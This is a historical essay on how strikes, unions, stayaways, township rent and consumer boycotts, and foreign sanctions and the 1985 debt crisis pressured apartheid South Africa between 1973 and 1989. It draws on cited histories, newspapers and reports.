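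Richard Turner, a politics lecturer in Durban, began the study of the 1973 strikes with colleagues and students. In February 1973 the government banned him from taking further part, so the 1974 first edition left out his name. The group worked mostly from newspaper reports because the people who had started the strikes had good reason to stay anonymous. Bonnin (2024), in *Writing the 1973 Durban strikes*, still regards the book as the most important research on the subject.

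### Durban, January to March 1973

At three in the morning on 9 January 1973, some men at the Coronation Brick and Tile works woke the others in the company compound and told them to go to the football stadium instead of to work. All of the nearly 2,000 African workers struck. Their minimum wage was R8.97 a week, and they asked for R20 and soon for R30. Other firms paid as badly, but the Zulu paramount chief, Goodwill Zwelithini, had visited the works in late 1972 and left many of the men expecting a raise in the new year.

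Managers had heard about the strike the day before and put out a notice that blamed Communist agitators and promised to punish the ringleaders severely. The acting general manager then refused to negotiate with 1,500 men on a football field and told them to elect a committee, to which one worker answered, "We don't need a committee."

Strikers at most other firms gave the same answer, because they expected employers to fire anyone who spoke for them. Many also insisted that they were not on strike and had only stopped work because they wanted more money. A committee with a list of demands would have made that claim harder to maintain.

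The chief persuaded the Coronation men to go back on the second day by promising to negotiate for them. A week later they turned down a raise of R1.50 and grudgingly accepted one of R2.07. Managers had taken the second offer to each plant separately, under police escort, so that the men could not reject it together.

Newspapers reported all this prominently, and small strikes followed. A tea-packing firm fired about 100 strikers who refused to return. Two weeks later it gave everyone the R3 they had asked for and took most of the strikers back. On 25 January workers walked out of a textile mill owned by the Frame Group, which paid especially badly, and by the next day about 6,000 of the group's African workers were on strike. They gathered at their factories instead of going home, so workers at neighboring factories could see them, and the strikes spread road by road.

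On 5 February, 3,000 Durban city workers stopped work, and within days 16,000 were out. Rubbish piled up, gravediggers joined the strike, and white volunteers unloaded food at the market. About 30,000 people were on strike across the city on 7 February. The city then told its workers to accept a raise of R2 a week or lose their jobs, and nearly all went back the next day. In all, the strikes probably affected more than 150 firms.

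Most strikers won raises of R1.50 to R2.50 a week, and many firms without strikes raised wages too. The lowest grade of African workers in Durban had averaged R10.45 a week in a 1971–72 survey, so their pay rose by about 14 to 24 percent. An African family of six needed about R78 a month, or R18 a week, to reach the poverty line. The R20 a week that strikers demanded would have put such a family just above that line, though some white observers thought the demand naive.

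### Why the police held back

Police had broken the African miners' strike of 1946 within days, but in Durban they mostly watched. They charged one march with batons and arrested 106 people. A court fined each of them R30 and suspended R25 of the fine. Striking was illegal, but the police commander said his force had nothing against people who demanded higher wages, provided they did not break the law.

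Turner thought that the lack of organization protected the strikers. In the 1950s police could break a mass strike by arresting its leaders, but in 1973 they could not find any. Each firm could also settle with its own workers over a rand or two without the government conceding anything. The government had other reasons to wait. Even an opposition politician who wanted a firmer line admitted that arresting 40,000 people would be impractical. And since most employers were English-speaking and probably voted for the opposition, National Party politicians could blame them for paying too little.

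Strikers in the textile mills were hard to replace quickly because of their skills. At one of the largest mills, only 11 percent of the weekly paid workers were unskilled. Another 75 percent did jobs that took up to a month's training and several months' experience to do at full speed.

That does not explain why police also held back from brickmakers and street cleaners. Most of these workers were easy to replace one at a time, and one ship-repair firm considered using convicts in place of its striking painters. But replacing workers across a whole city in the same week was much harder. The strikers could stop work together even though they had no union.

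### Shop stewards and recognition agreements

Turner found no sign that new unions led the Durban strikes, though Barrett and Mullins (1990) write in *South African trade unions* that they did. The textile union, whose members were Indian and Coloured, did try to negotiate, but most organizing of African workers came after the strikes.

Parliament gave Africans a limited right to strike in mid-1973. To keep unions out, the government also promoted factory committees, mostly "liaison committees" in which the employer chose half the members. By 1979 there were 2,626 liaison committees and only 302 works committees, which the workers elected. Lichtenstein (2013), in *From Durban to Wiehahn*, argues that union activists turned some works committees into the beginnings of union branches.

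The new unions were called independent because they stood outside the white-led union movement. Many practised workers' control, a method that Ulrich's *Only the Workers Can Free the Workers* (2007) traces to a group of unions in Natal in the 1970s. Their members included many migrant men in unskilled jobs and women who had recently become machine operators in the textile mills. Workers in each factory department elected a shop steward, told the steward what to ask for and expected regular reports back. If police arrested a union's officials, the stewards could keep the union running.

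The union then pressed the employer to sign a recognition agreement, a private contract that usually covered unskilled and semi-skilled workers. The agreement let stewards meet members at work, had the company deduct union dues from wages, and set procedures for grievances and often for discipline and layoffs. In return, the union promised not to strike while those procedures were being followed.

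These agreements made workers harder to replace without making them more skilled. A manager now had to follow a procedure before he could fire a machine operator and send for a replacement from the labor bureau.

### The Wiehahn Commission tries to control the unions

The Wiehahn Commission, which also called for abolishing job reservation, recommended in May 1979 that Africans be free to join registered unions. The government largely agreed. The commission said it wanted industrial peace, international legitimacy and the survival of free enterprise. Its critics on the left thought it wanted to control the unions, and Lichtenstein agrees.

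A union that registered would come under official supervision. It could then apply to join an industrial council, in which employers' associations and unions set minimum pay for a whole industry. White unions already sat on these councils, and any one of them could veto a newcomer. In the factories, the old liaison committees would continue under a new name and deal with everyday complaints. Black unions were strong in the factories, but they would have little to do there and would bargain instead in the councils, where they were weak.

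Many employers liked this plan. The steel and engineering employers' federation, whose 5,000 member firms employed about half a million people, told these firms to recognize only registered unions that joined the industrial council. It also advised them to keep union organizers out of their plants.

The plan failed because the unions could get much of what they wanted without the councils. A union supported by most of a factory's workers could stop production, and an employer who wanted production to resume had to talk to the union's stewards, whatever the federation advised. The government's National Manpower Commission counted more than 200 recognition agreements outside the official system in 1982. By 1986 it counted over 500, which covered between 400,000 and 500,000 Black workers.

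According to Geoffrey Wood's *South African Trade Unions in a Time of Adjustment* (2001), most of the independent Black unions eventually registered, but they went on striking. They also took employers to the new Industrial Court over unfair dismissals and other complaints. The court received 399 cases in 1984 and 2,042 in 1986.

Almost all the strikes of the early and mid-1980s broke the new labor law, but the government seldom prosecuted strikers under it. The police more often used security laws against the unions, detaining at least 400 unionists and workers between April 1981 and April 1983. Neil Aggett, an organizer for a food workers' union, died in detention in 1982.

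### Members, strikes and days lost

Barrett and Mullins give the totals for all unions in 1976 and 1990. The other figures come from Turner, Geoffrey Wood and Time's *South Africa Fighting On*. COSATU is the Congress of South African Trade Unions, the federation that most of the large independent unions formed in 1985.

| Year | Members | Unions counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 16,040 | African unions |
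| 1976 | 670,000 | Registered unions, mostly white, Coloured and Indian |
| 1985 | 400,000 | COSATU |
| 1988 | 700,000 | COSATU |
| 1990 | 1.2 million | COSATU |
| 1990 | 2.5 million | All unions |

Union membership rose from about 12 percent of the workforce in 1976 to about 35 percent in 1990. The 1976 figure excludes the unregistered African unions, so the comparison slightly overstates the growth.

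South Africa had 370 strikes in 1973, with 229,281 working days lost, according to official figures. Strikes fell to a low point in 1977, after the government had crushed the Soweto uprising. The number rose to 394 in 1982, with 302,489 working days lost, and to nearly 800 by 1986, before reaching a record in 1987.

Figures for days lost to strikes are less reliable than those for the number of strikes. Officials left the large stoppage over Aggett's death out of the 1982 figures because they regarded it as only a sympathy strike. *Strikes and Stayaways in Relation to Political Developments in South Africa 1970-1987* (Wood, 1989) compares the official count with those of an employer and of researchers who used press reports. The totals differed but mostly rose and fell together, so the trend is fairly reliable.

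### Should unions join township politics?

Before COSATU, the strongest group of independent unions was the Federation of South African Trade Unions (FOSATU), founded in 1979. Its leaders kept some distance from the ANC and from the organizations leading protests in the townships. Supporters of this approach became known as "workerists", and supporters of a close alliance with township groups as "populists".

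The workerists pointed to the 1950s, when an ANC-aligned union federation had focused on political campaigns and, as they saw it, neglected the factories. FOSATU's general secretary, Joe Foster, added in a 1982 speech that popular movements elsewhere in Africa had overthrown colonial rulers and then turned against the workers who had supported them. He argued that workers should take part in the wider struggle but needed their own organization that could outlast it.

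The populists thought a union that dealt only with wages ignored much of what made its members' lives hard. A steward might win a raise for a man who still needed a pass to live near his job. Many workers agreed. In the Los Angeles Times article *S. Africa Black Unions Lead Fight Against Apartheid*, one shop steward said that members had come to see economic and political issues as inseparable.

Staying out of politics also no longer gave unions much protection. After a two-day stayaway around Johannesburg in November 1984, police detained FOSATU's president and about fifty other unionists, and the authorities sent hundreds of people back to the bantustans. The following year FOSATU's unions helped found COSATU, which in 1987 endorsed the Freedom Charter, the program that the ANC and its allies had adopted in 1955. The workerists had lost the argument about alliances, but COSATU's unions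 kept the system of stewards and factory meetings that the workerists had built.

### The mineworkers' strike of 1987

COSATU's largest member was the National Union of Mineworkers, led by Cyril Ramaphosa, who later became South Africa's president. In August 1987 the union called a strike at the gold and coal mines for a 30 percent raise. The owners had already given raises of 15 to 23 percent and refused to discuss larger ones.

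The union claimed 340,000 strikers at the peak, out of 600,000 Black miners. The Chamber of Mines said no more than 240,000 had struck, but admitted that the strikers had shut down about a third of the mines. The strike lasted three weeks. In the final week, Anglo American fired at least 36,000 men and prepared to fire 20,000 more, and a related company fired nearly 10,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mineworkers' Strike Ends in S. Africa*, nine miners died, most of them in clashes with mine guards.

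The union then gave in on pay and accepted the wages the owners had offered at the start. It gained only better vacation pay and death benefits and a promise to rehire as many of the fired men as possible. Ramaphosa called this a stalemate. The union's membership began to fall in 1988.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Striking miners' retreat deals setback to black activism in S. Africa* points to the ready supply of workers in the homelands and neighboring countries to explain the retreat. The history of miners' pay supports this explanation. African miners' real wages had hardly risen for decades until 1973–74, when they rose sharply, partly because the gold price was high and partly because the owners were worried about their supply of workers. Malawi stopped recruitment after a plane crash killed 74 of its miners, a coup in Portugal put Mozambique on the way to independence, and South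 Africans preferred factory work. The mines therefore raised wages to attract more South Africans. By 1987 mass unemployment had given the owners plenty of other men to hire.

By the mid-1980s, unemployment no longer kept workers from striking. Geoffrey Wood found that strikes had generally become rarer as unemployment rose in the mid-1970s, but that both increased after 1984. Miners were willing to strike even though other men were waiting for their jobs, but those men made it easier for the mine owners to win.

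The owners could replace strikers, and they could also withstand the losses longer. Stockbrokers and researchers estimated that the strike cost the companies up to $15 million a day in revenue and the strikers at least $2.5 million a day in wages. But the companies had reserves and could later mine the gold they left in the ground in August, while many strikers supported five or six relatives and had little to live on without a wage.

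The same year, Black unions won hard-fought strikes against the state railways and OK Bazaars, a department store chain. Shop assistants were probably no harder to replace than miners, but a store may never recover a week's sales lost to a competitor, and few retailers had a mining company's reserves.

The owners did not treat the miners as wholly replaceable either. Anglo American agreed to take back as many as it could, and its head of industrial relations, Bobby Godsell, spoke of the two sides' "inevitable interdependence". The owners had defeated the wage demand, but the union survived and kept its right to bargain, so they would have to negotiate with it again the next year.

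### Stayaways and the labor law of 1988

A stayaway involved far more workers than the miners' strike, lasted a much shorter time, and made demands that no employer could meet. About 1.5 million workers stayed home on May Day 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1 Million Blacks Stay Away From Jobs in S. Africa*. About as many did so on 16 June that year, and again over two days in May 1987 during a whites-only election.

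In February 1988 the government barred COSATU from political activity and effectively banned 17 other organizations. It was also preparing a new labor law. The South African History Archive's *Crushing the Labour Relations Act* describes the law as an attempt to undo many of the reforms of 1979 by making it easier to fire workers and harder to strike. Employers denied that it would undermine those reforms.

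COSATU answered with three days of "national peaceful protest" from 6 to 8 June. The state of emergency made it illegal even to call for a stayaway. The magazine Learn and Teach reported that a woman at one meeting said "staysoft" to avoid the word, and people kept using the name.

Work in Progress (1988), a left-wing magazine, estimated that between 2.5 and 3 million people stayed away on each of the three days. *South Africa Two Million Act* puts the figure at almost two million, and South African History Online notes that support dropped in some areas after the first day. All three sources call it the largest stayaway the country had seen. The Christian Science Monitor's *South African blacks pull off national strike* reported an employers' organization's estimate that 90 percent of Black workers around Johannesburg were out on the first day.

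Even the lower figure would mean almost six million lost working days if turnout held up for all three days. The miners' strike amounted to between 3.6 and 5.1 million lost days if every striker missed fifteen shifts. So the stayaway probably stopped more work in three days than the miners' strike had in three weeks, and each worker lost only three days' pay.

Mass dismissals were also much less of a threat. Anglo American could recruit tens of thousands of miners, but employers could not replace two million workers within days. Workers whom companies could easily replace individually had a good deal of leverage when nearly everyone stayed home. But workers too poor to strike for a month could not stay home for a month either, so the government only had to wait three days.

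The South African History Archive puts the loss at about R500 million. Employers agreed to discuss the law with COSATU and its smaller rival, the National Council of Trade Unions, but it still came into force on 1 September 1988.

### What the strikes won

Strikes forced employers to raise wages in 1973, pushed the government into legalizing African unions in 1979, and gave hundreds of thousands of workers some protection against dismissal. A white government would have been very unlikely to grant these rights in the 1970s if Black workers had struck as rarely as they did in the 1960s.

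Strikes did less to raise pay in the 1980s. Black workers' real wages rose until 1984 and then began to fall, even as strikes became more frequent. The additional strikes may have kept wages from falling further, but they did not make up for inflation and a weak economy.

The effect on white rule is harder to measure. The historian Hermann Giliomee argues that once Africans had rights at work but no vote, their unions were almost bound to use those rights to demand the vote. The stayaways support his argument, and they also showed that the government could silence political organizations under a state of emergency and still fail to get people to work. By the late 1980s ministers could not promise white business an obedient workforce, which had been one of apartheid's main benefits to employers.

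But the strikes alone did not force the government to share power. Three months after the largest stayaway in the country's history, ministers went ahead with the law the strikers had opposed, and they still offered Africans no vote for Parliament. Most of the cost of a stayaway fell first on employers. They could end a wage strike by raising pay, but they could not grant the vote and could only press the government to do so.

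## Township revolt, consumer boycotts and emergency rule, 1976–1989

On 16 June 1976, police in Soweto, a large African township outside Johannesburg, fired on schoolchildren who were marching against an order to teach half their subjects in Afrikaans. Protests spread to much of the country, and an official inquiry counted 575 deaths by the following February. In *Beyond our wildest dreams*, van Kessel (2000) describes this as an isolated student revolt. Workers sometimes stayed home in support, but schoolchildren had no labor or rent to withhold, and the government had crushed the protests by the end of 1977. From 1979 student activists worked to form alliances with unions and residents' associations, and whole townships took part in the next revolt, which began in September 1984.

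### A vote for some and councils for the rest

P. W. Botha, who became prime minister in 1978 and president in 1984, tried to win over some Black people without giving up white control. In a 1983 referendum, about two-thirds of white voters approved a new constitution that gave Coloured and Indian voters their own chambers of Parliament but gave none to Africans, the large majority of the population. An electoral college of 50 white, 25 Coloured and 13 Indian members chose the president, so the majority party in the white chamber could always decide who it would be.

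A 1982 law gave urban Africans local councils instead. According to van Kessel, Botha pictured the townships as partly self-governing city-states and asked why Soweto could not be independent if Luxembourg was. But apartheid had put nearly all the shops and factories in white towns, which collected the taxes on them. The councils had to pay for services mostly out of rents and fees, so many residents first heard from their new representatives through demands for more money.

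The United Democratic Front (UDF), an alliance of civic, youth, church and other groups close to the ANC, formed in August 1983 to oppose both measures. Of the 575 organizations at its launch, 235 were branches of a single church youth group, so its reputation as a front of 600 organizations and two million people made it sound more solid than it was. Its election boycotts still went well. Only 21 percent of potential voters voted in the council elections of late 1983. In August 1984, turnout was about 31 percent among registered Coloured voters and about 20 percent among registered Indian voters.

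Some of the new councilors knew they were unpopular. In March 1984 Soweto's council asked the government for higher pay because the job was dangerous, and said that over 90 percent of residents completely rejected the council. By June attackers had petrol-bombed the homes of five councilors, some more than once, according to *township protests*, a report in the anti-apartheid bulletin Focus.

### The Vaal, September 1984

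The revolt started in the Vaal Triangle, an industrial area south of Johannesburg. Average rents there rose from R11.87 a month in 1977 to R62.56 in 1984, which the South African History Archive puts at R10 more than in any other township in the country. The Lekoa town council then announced another increase, of R5.90 on some houses, from 1 September. Schwartz, in *The Vaal Triangle Upheaval*, calls the increase the last straw for people already facing recession and high unemployment.

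A residents' association called a stayaway for 3 September. About 60 percent of workers stayed home, and 2,000 people in Sebokeng marched on the offices that ran the township. Fourteen people died that day in clashes with the police. Truth Commission findings published by the broadcaster SABC put the death toll at 90 by the end of the month, including four councilors. Youths hacked Sharpeville's deputy mayor, Sam Dlamini, to death and burned his body, according to South African History Online's *Sharpeville Deputy Mayor killed*. The government answered with a joint army and police operation.

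In October more than 2,000 residents of Sebokeng and neighboring Evaton met and called on their councils to resign. According to *town councils rejected*, another Focus report, the Sebokeng residents decided to stop paying rent until the council lowered it.

### How townships became ungovernable

In 1985 the exiled ANC called on people to make the townships ungovernable, but residents had already been doing this for months. Van Kessel thinks most of the action was spontaneous and the UDF's influence was mostly indirect.

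White officials had few direct dealings with township residents and relied on Black councilors, policemen and clerks who lived in the townships. Councilors could stay in office despite low election turnout, but much less easily when neighbors boycotted their shops or burned down their houses. In Tumahole, in the Orange Free State, residents boycotted the mayor's supermarket and butchery in July 1984 over a planned rent increase. Police attacked a march and a youth died in custody, and the mayor then resigned. In Alexandra, a township bordering Johannesburg's white suburbs, councilors and policemen fled with their families in February 1986, and some ended up in tents in the police station yard.

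The government had depended on township officials much as an employer depends on workers, and after the first killings it had trouble replacing them. It could send soldiers, but they cost more and could not easily collect rent from a whole township. Rent boycotts were hard to punish for the same reason as mass stayaways. The government could evict one family in arrears, but evicting everyone would have emptied the townships where white employers' workers lived.

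In some townships residents built their own system to replace the councils. In Alexandra, where several families shared a yard, activists planned a committee for each yard. Yard committees would send delegates to block committees, which would send delegates to street committees. In February 1986 the activists held meetings almost every night about the lack of drains, overcrowding and rents. Young activists searched people for weapons and told shebeens, the informal bars, to close at nine. Residents had long complained that the police ignored crime, and at first the patrols were popular. People's courts heard quarrels between neighbors and within families.

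The township revolt involved a good deal of terror. Crowds killed people they suspected of informing for the police, sometimes by "necklacing", putting a gasoline-soaked tire around the victim's neck and setting it alight. In Alexandra, people burned a woman they suspected of being a witch. Experienced activists tried to restrain the younger ones, but the police kept detaining the experienced ones. Murphy Morobe, a UDF leader, later admitted that when the councilors left, activists had not known what to do with the authority that fell to them.

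The police also killed many people. At Langa, near Port Elizabeth, they shot dead at least 19 people on 21 March 1985. Residents said the victims had been walking peacefully to a funeral. By September 1986, two years after the revolt began, political violence had killed more than 2,200 people, most of them Black, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Marks a Grim Anniversary Today*.

### White shops and Black customers

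White businesses needed Black people as customers as well as workers. Jill Nattrass, an economist at the University of Natal, estimated in 1985 that the Black share of all personal income had risen from 26 to 40 percent in a decade. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's black boycott takes hold*, which reports her figures, adds that Black spending made up nearly half of the consumer goods market's yearly growth. By 1989, seven of every ten rand spent in central Johannesburg came from Black customers, according to The Economist's *Sanctions do hurt, but will they move S. Africa?*.

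The Johannesburg figure does not represent the whole country. Hyslop (2005) notes in *Shopping during a Revolution* that white customers had been moving to suburban malls since the 1970s, and that four of the city center's big department stores closed in the mid-1980s. Black customers' share of spending in the center would have risen even if they had spent no more than before. Still, the shops that stayed in the center could not survive without Black customers.

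A consumer boycott also had advantages over a strike. No employer could fire a shopper for staying away, at least not directly, and people without jobs could join. But some businesses retaliated. Firms in East London had laid off Black staff during one boycott, and in March 1986 organizers warned they would intensify the next one if this happened again, according to *consumer boycotts*, also in Focus.

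Black people's spending money came largely from wages, so their power as customers depended partly on employers' need for their work. That power worked only on businesses that sold to them. Jeremy Cronin, a Communist Party leader, describes business and the townships as locked in an "antagonistic but reciprocal dependence". A shopkeeper in Port Elizabeth depended on Black people as both workers and customers, while a gold mine needed them as workers but sold its gold abroad.

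### Port Elizabeth, 1985–1986

A group of township women in Port Elizabeth, which grew from 150 to 700 members within weeks, came up with the idea for the best-known boycott. The women wanted to start at once, but local leaders hesitated, according to the South African History Archive's *Consumer Boycotts*, because they wanted clear demands and more time to prepare. Activists spread the word at funerals, some of which drew up to 60,000 people.

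The boycott of white-owned shops began in mid-July 1985. Its organizers wanted the troops out of the townships, public facilities open to everyone and an end to discrimination at work. Observers reported that nearly every Black shopper complied. The Progressive Federal Party, the liberal opposition in the white chamber of parliament, surveyed 43 of the affected shops soon afterwards. Two had closed, and 18 had lost 80 to 100 percent of their turnover.

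The boycott's success probably did not lead the government to declare a state of emergency, although the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies, says it did. The boycott was less than a week old and mostly confined to the eastern Cape, while the emergency covered 36 districts, many of them around Johannesburg, and followed ten months of revolt. The emergency did help spread the boycotts, because police were now banning meetings and detaining leaders, and not shopping was one of the few safe ways to protest. The organizers added the end of the emergency and the release of political prisoners to their demands.

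By September, after eight weeks of poor sales, the white shopkeepers in the city's chamber of commerce were calling on the government to repeal discriminatory laws, bring Black people into central decision-making and restore a common citizenship. The people they needed to negotiate with were in detention or afraid of being detained, so in November they arranged for the release of Black leaders, and the organizers suspended the boycott until March. Shops got their Christmas trade, and organizers did not have to ask families to go without Christmas shopping.

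The government lifted the emergency in March 1986 but did not meet the boycott organizers' other demands by their deadline of 31 March, so the organizers resumed the boycott the next day. Twenty white business leaders in the city formed a committee that called for the complete end of apartheid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's white-owned businesses feel bite of black boycotts*. After about nine weeks the government declared a new emergency, and police ended the boycott by arresting thousands of people and raiding the offices of the organizations behind it.

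Consumer boycotts won most where the people losing money could meet the demands. In the small town of Adelaide, Black residents wanted grazing for their cattle, water points and electricity. The white mayor met their leaders and took the list to the regional authorities, and residents suspended the boycott. In Port Alfred, businessmen got a detained organizer released. But white traders had no power to withdraw the army from a township or grant the vote.

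The police saw how much a boycott depended on Black shopkeepers, who gave people somewhere else to shop. They detained five Black businessmen near Johannesburg and closed their shops. They also stopped delivery trucks from reaching township stores in Daveyton, according to *Workers and the Politics of Consumer Boycotts*, a 1986 article in the South African Labour Bulletin.

Township shops usually charged more than white shops, sometimes by as much as 40 percent when demand rose, and some people boycotted white shops unwillingly. The Labour Bulletin article reports that youths in Crossroads, near Cape Town, made people eat raw meat or detergent they had bought, and forced domestic workers to throw away groceries their employers had given them. Its author thought that organizers used more force where they had less support. A white baker in Krugersdorp, west of Johannesburg, told Hyslop's interviewer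 that her sales to Black customers rose during boycotts because nobody was watching her suburban shop. The almost total compliance in Port Elizabeth probably reflected wide support, given how the boycott started, but it is impossible to tell from low sales alone how many people stayed away by choice.

### Two emergencies

Under the emergency of July 1985, police could detain people without a warrant for 14 days, and the minister could extend the detention. Police could also impose curfews and close any business they thought was helping a boycott. By the time Botha lifted the emergency in March 1986, police had detained almost 8,000 people and charged over 22,000, mostly with public violence. The revolt had spread, and foreign banks had become alarmed.

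The second emergency began on 12 June 1986 and covered the whole country, and the government renewed it every year until 1990. Soldiers occupied townships, and police arrested tens of thousands of UDF activists. This time the emergency suppressed protest, at least on the streets. Van Kessel writes that many activists still expected liberation any day for some months, but the opposition then became fragmented and demoralized, and by early 1987 Black resistance seemed to be over.

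The government could use troops to clear a street of stone-throwers, but it had more trouble getting people to cooperate. Many households in Soweto stopped paying rent in June 1986, and the boycott lasted through the emergency until the authorities agreed to write off the arrears in 1990. Troops could not persuade residents to accept the councils, provide the councils with an income, or prevent the stayaway of June 1988.

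In January 1989 political detainees began a hunger strike, and the government released many of them. They rejoined an opposition that now called itself the Mass Democratic Movement, a loose alliance of the UDF, COSATU and others. That winter it organized the Defiance Campaign, in which Black patients asked for treatment at white hospitals and crowds went to whites-only beaches. The campaign built up to the parliamentary election of 6 September. *Defiance consolidates resistance* (International Defence and Aid Fund, 1989) reports that millions of workers stayed home that day. A week later F. W. de Klerk, who had just replaced Botha as president, allowed a huge protest march through Cape Town.

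### Could the government have held on?

The township revolt was at its strongest in the first half of 1986, and the government answered it with soldiers. De Klerk did not legalize the ANC until February 1990, after three years in which the townships had been much quieter. This timing fits poorly with the argument, made in a history of the period on South African History Online, that the rising of 1984–1986 made apartheid unworkable and forced the government to negotiate. Most of the dead were Black, the army remained loyal, and the fighting reached few white suburbs. Hyslop concludes that continued military rule was a real option, though it would have brought a wider war and economic decline.

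The main evidence against this view is the revival of the opposition in 1989. Wood argues that the state could contain the insurgency but not end it, and the speed of the revival supports her. Two and a half years of mass detention had not destroyed the opposition's networks or made the councils acceptable. But the government's choices also helped the revival. Ministers could have kept the hunger strikers locked up, and de Klerk could have sent the police against the Cape Town march, as Botha probably would have.

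The government could probably have held on by force for many more years if whites had been willing to accept the taxes, lost business and military service this required. Hyslop doubts that they were. He argues that many whites had come to care more about their own standard of living than about white rule, and that they began to think they could keep their standard of living without it. His evidence comes from interviews on the West Rand between 1993 and 1995, when whites had good reason to say that they had never been racists. But Krugersdorp, a West Rand town, is a hard test for his argument, because the far right won its council in 1988. By the early 1990s the town's white traders, facing repeated boycotts, were desperate for a deal with Black organizations.

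## Sanctions, disinvestment and the 1985 debt standstill

South African business also depended on foreigners, who bought its minerals, sold it most of its machinery and lent it money. In 1959 the ANC's president, Albert Luthuli, asked them to boycott the economy. Davis (1993), a longtime sanctions campaigner, writes in *Squeezing Apartheid* that the Western powers on the UN Security Council vetoed every attempt to make economic sanctions compulsory. Governments, companies and banks therefore acted piecemeal. *Sanctions and the South African Economy* (Overseas Development Institute, 1986) gives dates for most of the government measures.

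| Measure | Who imposed it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Arms embargo | UN Security Council | Voluntary from 1963, compulsory from 1977 |
| Oil embargo | African and Arab states; later Britain, Norway and Denmark | 1973; 1979–1981 |
| Trade bans | The United States, the European Community, most Commonwealth countries and others | Mostly 1985–1986 |
| Company withdrawal | Foreign firms, many under pressure at home | Mostly 1984–1989 |
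| Refusal of credit | American banks, then others | From July 1985 |

As with a strike, the damage depended on how cheaply South Africa could replace what others withheld.

### Arms and oil at a premium

South Africa could usually find someone to sell it arms and oil, but it paid extra. Davis puts the markup on black-market arms at up to 100 percent and says the embargo left the air force with outdated planes. Iran supplied most of the oil until 1979, and the government then bought mainly on the spot market. President Botha revealed in April 1986 that the country had paid R22 billion more than prevailing prices for its oil between 1974 and 1984. According to ODI, this equaled about 10 percent of export earnings.

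The state-backed company Sasol also made oil from coal. Its plants met about 35 percent of the country's needs, but in 1983 a barrel cost around $75 to produce, more than twice the world price. The embargo does not account for all of that expense. Sparks (2016), in *Between 'Artificial Economics' and the 'Discipline of the Market'*, points out that South African interest in synthetic fuel predated the sanctions, and the first plant opened in 1955. In *South Africa* (1986), a secret assessment later declassified, the CIA estimated that the government had also stored enough crude oil for three years of normal use.

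### Trade bans

President Ronald Reagan opposed sanctions but in 1985 banned imports of Krugerrands, South Africa's gold coins, and new loans to its government. Congress wanted more. In October 1986 it overrode his veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which banned:

- imports of South African coal, iron, steel, uranium, textiles and farm products
- exports of oil, arms and nuclear technology to South Africa, and of computers to agencies that enforced apartheid
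- new American loans and investment
- direct air links

The European Community had agreed a month earlier to stop importing gold coins, iron and steel. ODI calculated that the American and European import bans together covered goods worth about $1.3 billion, or 7 percent of South Africa's exports in 1985. The gold price rose by some $60 an ounce between April and September 1986. Each $50 increase was worth about $1 billion a year to South Africa, so the rise nearly made up for the value of the banned exports.

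The bans also had loopholes. Coulibaly, in *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*, a 2005 study for the US Federal Reserve, describes how the United States still admitted lobster tails that South Africans had caught in South African waters if a foreign ship processed them. Protectionist lobbies, which cared more about competition than about apartheid, had helped choose which imports the United States banned. Individual South African industries lost sales, but South Africa's total exports and imports kept growing.

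### Companies that left and factories that stayed

American campaigners had more success with companies. They pressed universities, churches, pension funds and local governments to sell their shares in firms that did business in South Africa (divestment), hoping the firms would then pull out (disinvestment). By the end of 1991, 28 states, 25 counties and 91 cities had taken some economic action, and some of these governments gave preference when purchasing to firms without South African ties. Executives began to call this kind of pressure the "hassle factor".

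Between 350 and 400 American companies had direct investments in South Africa in January 1984. Seven left that year, 39 in 1985 and 40 in 1986, and by mid-1988 only 136 remained. Those that left included IBM, General Motors and Coca-Cola. Barclays, the British bank that had owned much of South Africa's largest bank, sold its stake in November 1986.

Most of the departing firms sold their operations to South Africans, who usually kept production going with few changes. Many of the sellers also kept doing business in the country through licenses, franchises or distributors.

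The government made it expensive for foreign companies to leave. From September 1985 they had to take the proceeds of a sale out in "financial rands", a separate currency for investment that traded well below the ordinary rand. At the end of November 1986 a pound cost R3.20 in ordinary rands and R6.46 in financial rands, so an owner who sold a factory for R6.46 million took home £1 million instead of about £2 million. Reason's *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa?* quotes the economist Thomas Hazlett's estimate that South African businesses gained at least $5 billion to $10 billion by buying from departing Western firms at very low prices.

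That was a loss for the sellers, but South Africa gained less than it seems, because local investors who bought an existing factory had less money left to build a new one. ODI thought the greatest harm was to confidence, because each departure made other investors consider leaving too.

### The debt crisis of 1985

By the early 1980s foreigners preferred to lend to South Africa rather than own businesses there, and they lent for shorter periods. Hirsch (1989), in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*, shows that the share of foreign debt due within a year rose from 49 percent in 1980 to 72 percent in 1985.

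South African banks borrowed this way because interest rates at home were very high, with the prime rate at 25 percent in August 1984. A bank could borrow in New York for a few months, lend the money in Johannesburg for several years and keep the difference in interest, as long as the New York bank kept renewing the loan. The Reserve Bank, South Africa's central bank, encouraged the borrowing without keeping track of when the loans fell due.

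The rand was losing value as the gold price fell, which made dollar debts much harder to repay. Someone who borrowed $1 million in early 1980, when a rand was worth $1.30, received about R770,000. By the third quarter of 1985, a rand was worth $0.40, and repaying that loan took R2.5 million. Between 1980 and 1985, the country's foreign debt grew by 39 percent in dollars but nearly fivefold in rand.

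The crisis itself took about six weeks:

1. On 20 July 1985 Botha declared the state of emergency. Shares on the Johannesburg stock exchange lost R11 billion in value within a week, and on 25 July France suspended new investment.
2. On 31 July Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, decided not to renew its loans as they came due. The news took 11.5 percent off the rand within a few hours, as The Press' *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985) reported. Other American banks followed Chase in August, and British ones soon began to withhold new credit.
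3. On 15 August Botha gave a speech to his party in Natal that foreign governments and bankers hoped would announce bold reforms. The rand fell another 20 percent the next morning.
4. On 27 August, with the rand at a record low of $0.35, the government halted trading in shares and foreign currency. Gerhard de Kock, the governor of the Reserve Bank, flew to London, New York and Washington to ask for help but got none.
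5. At the start of September the government announced a debt standstill. It stopped repaying the principal on loans that eventually came to about $14 billion, out of a total foreign debt of about $24 billion. It went on paying interest, and it exempted trade credits, IMF loans and debts with a government guarantee so that it could still borrow a little.

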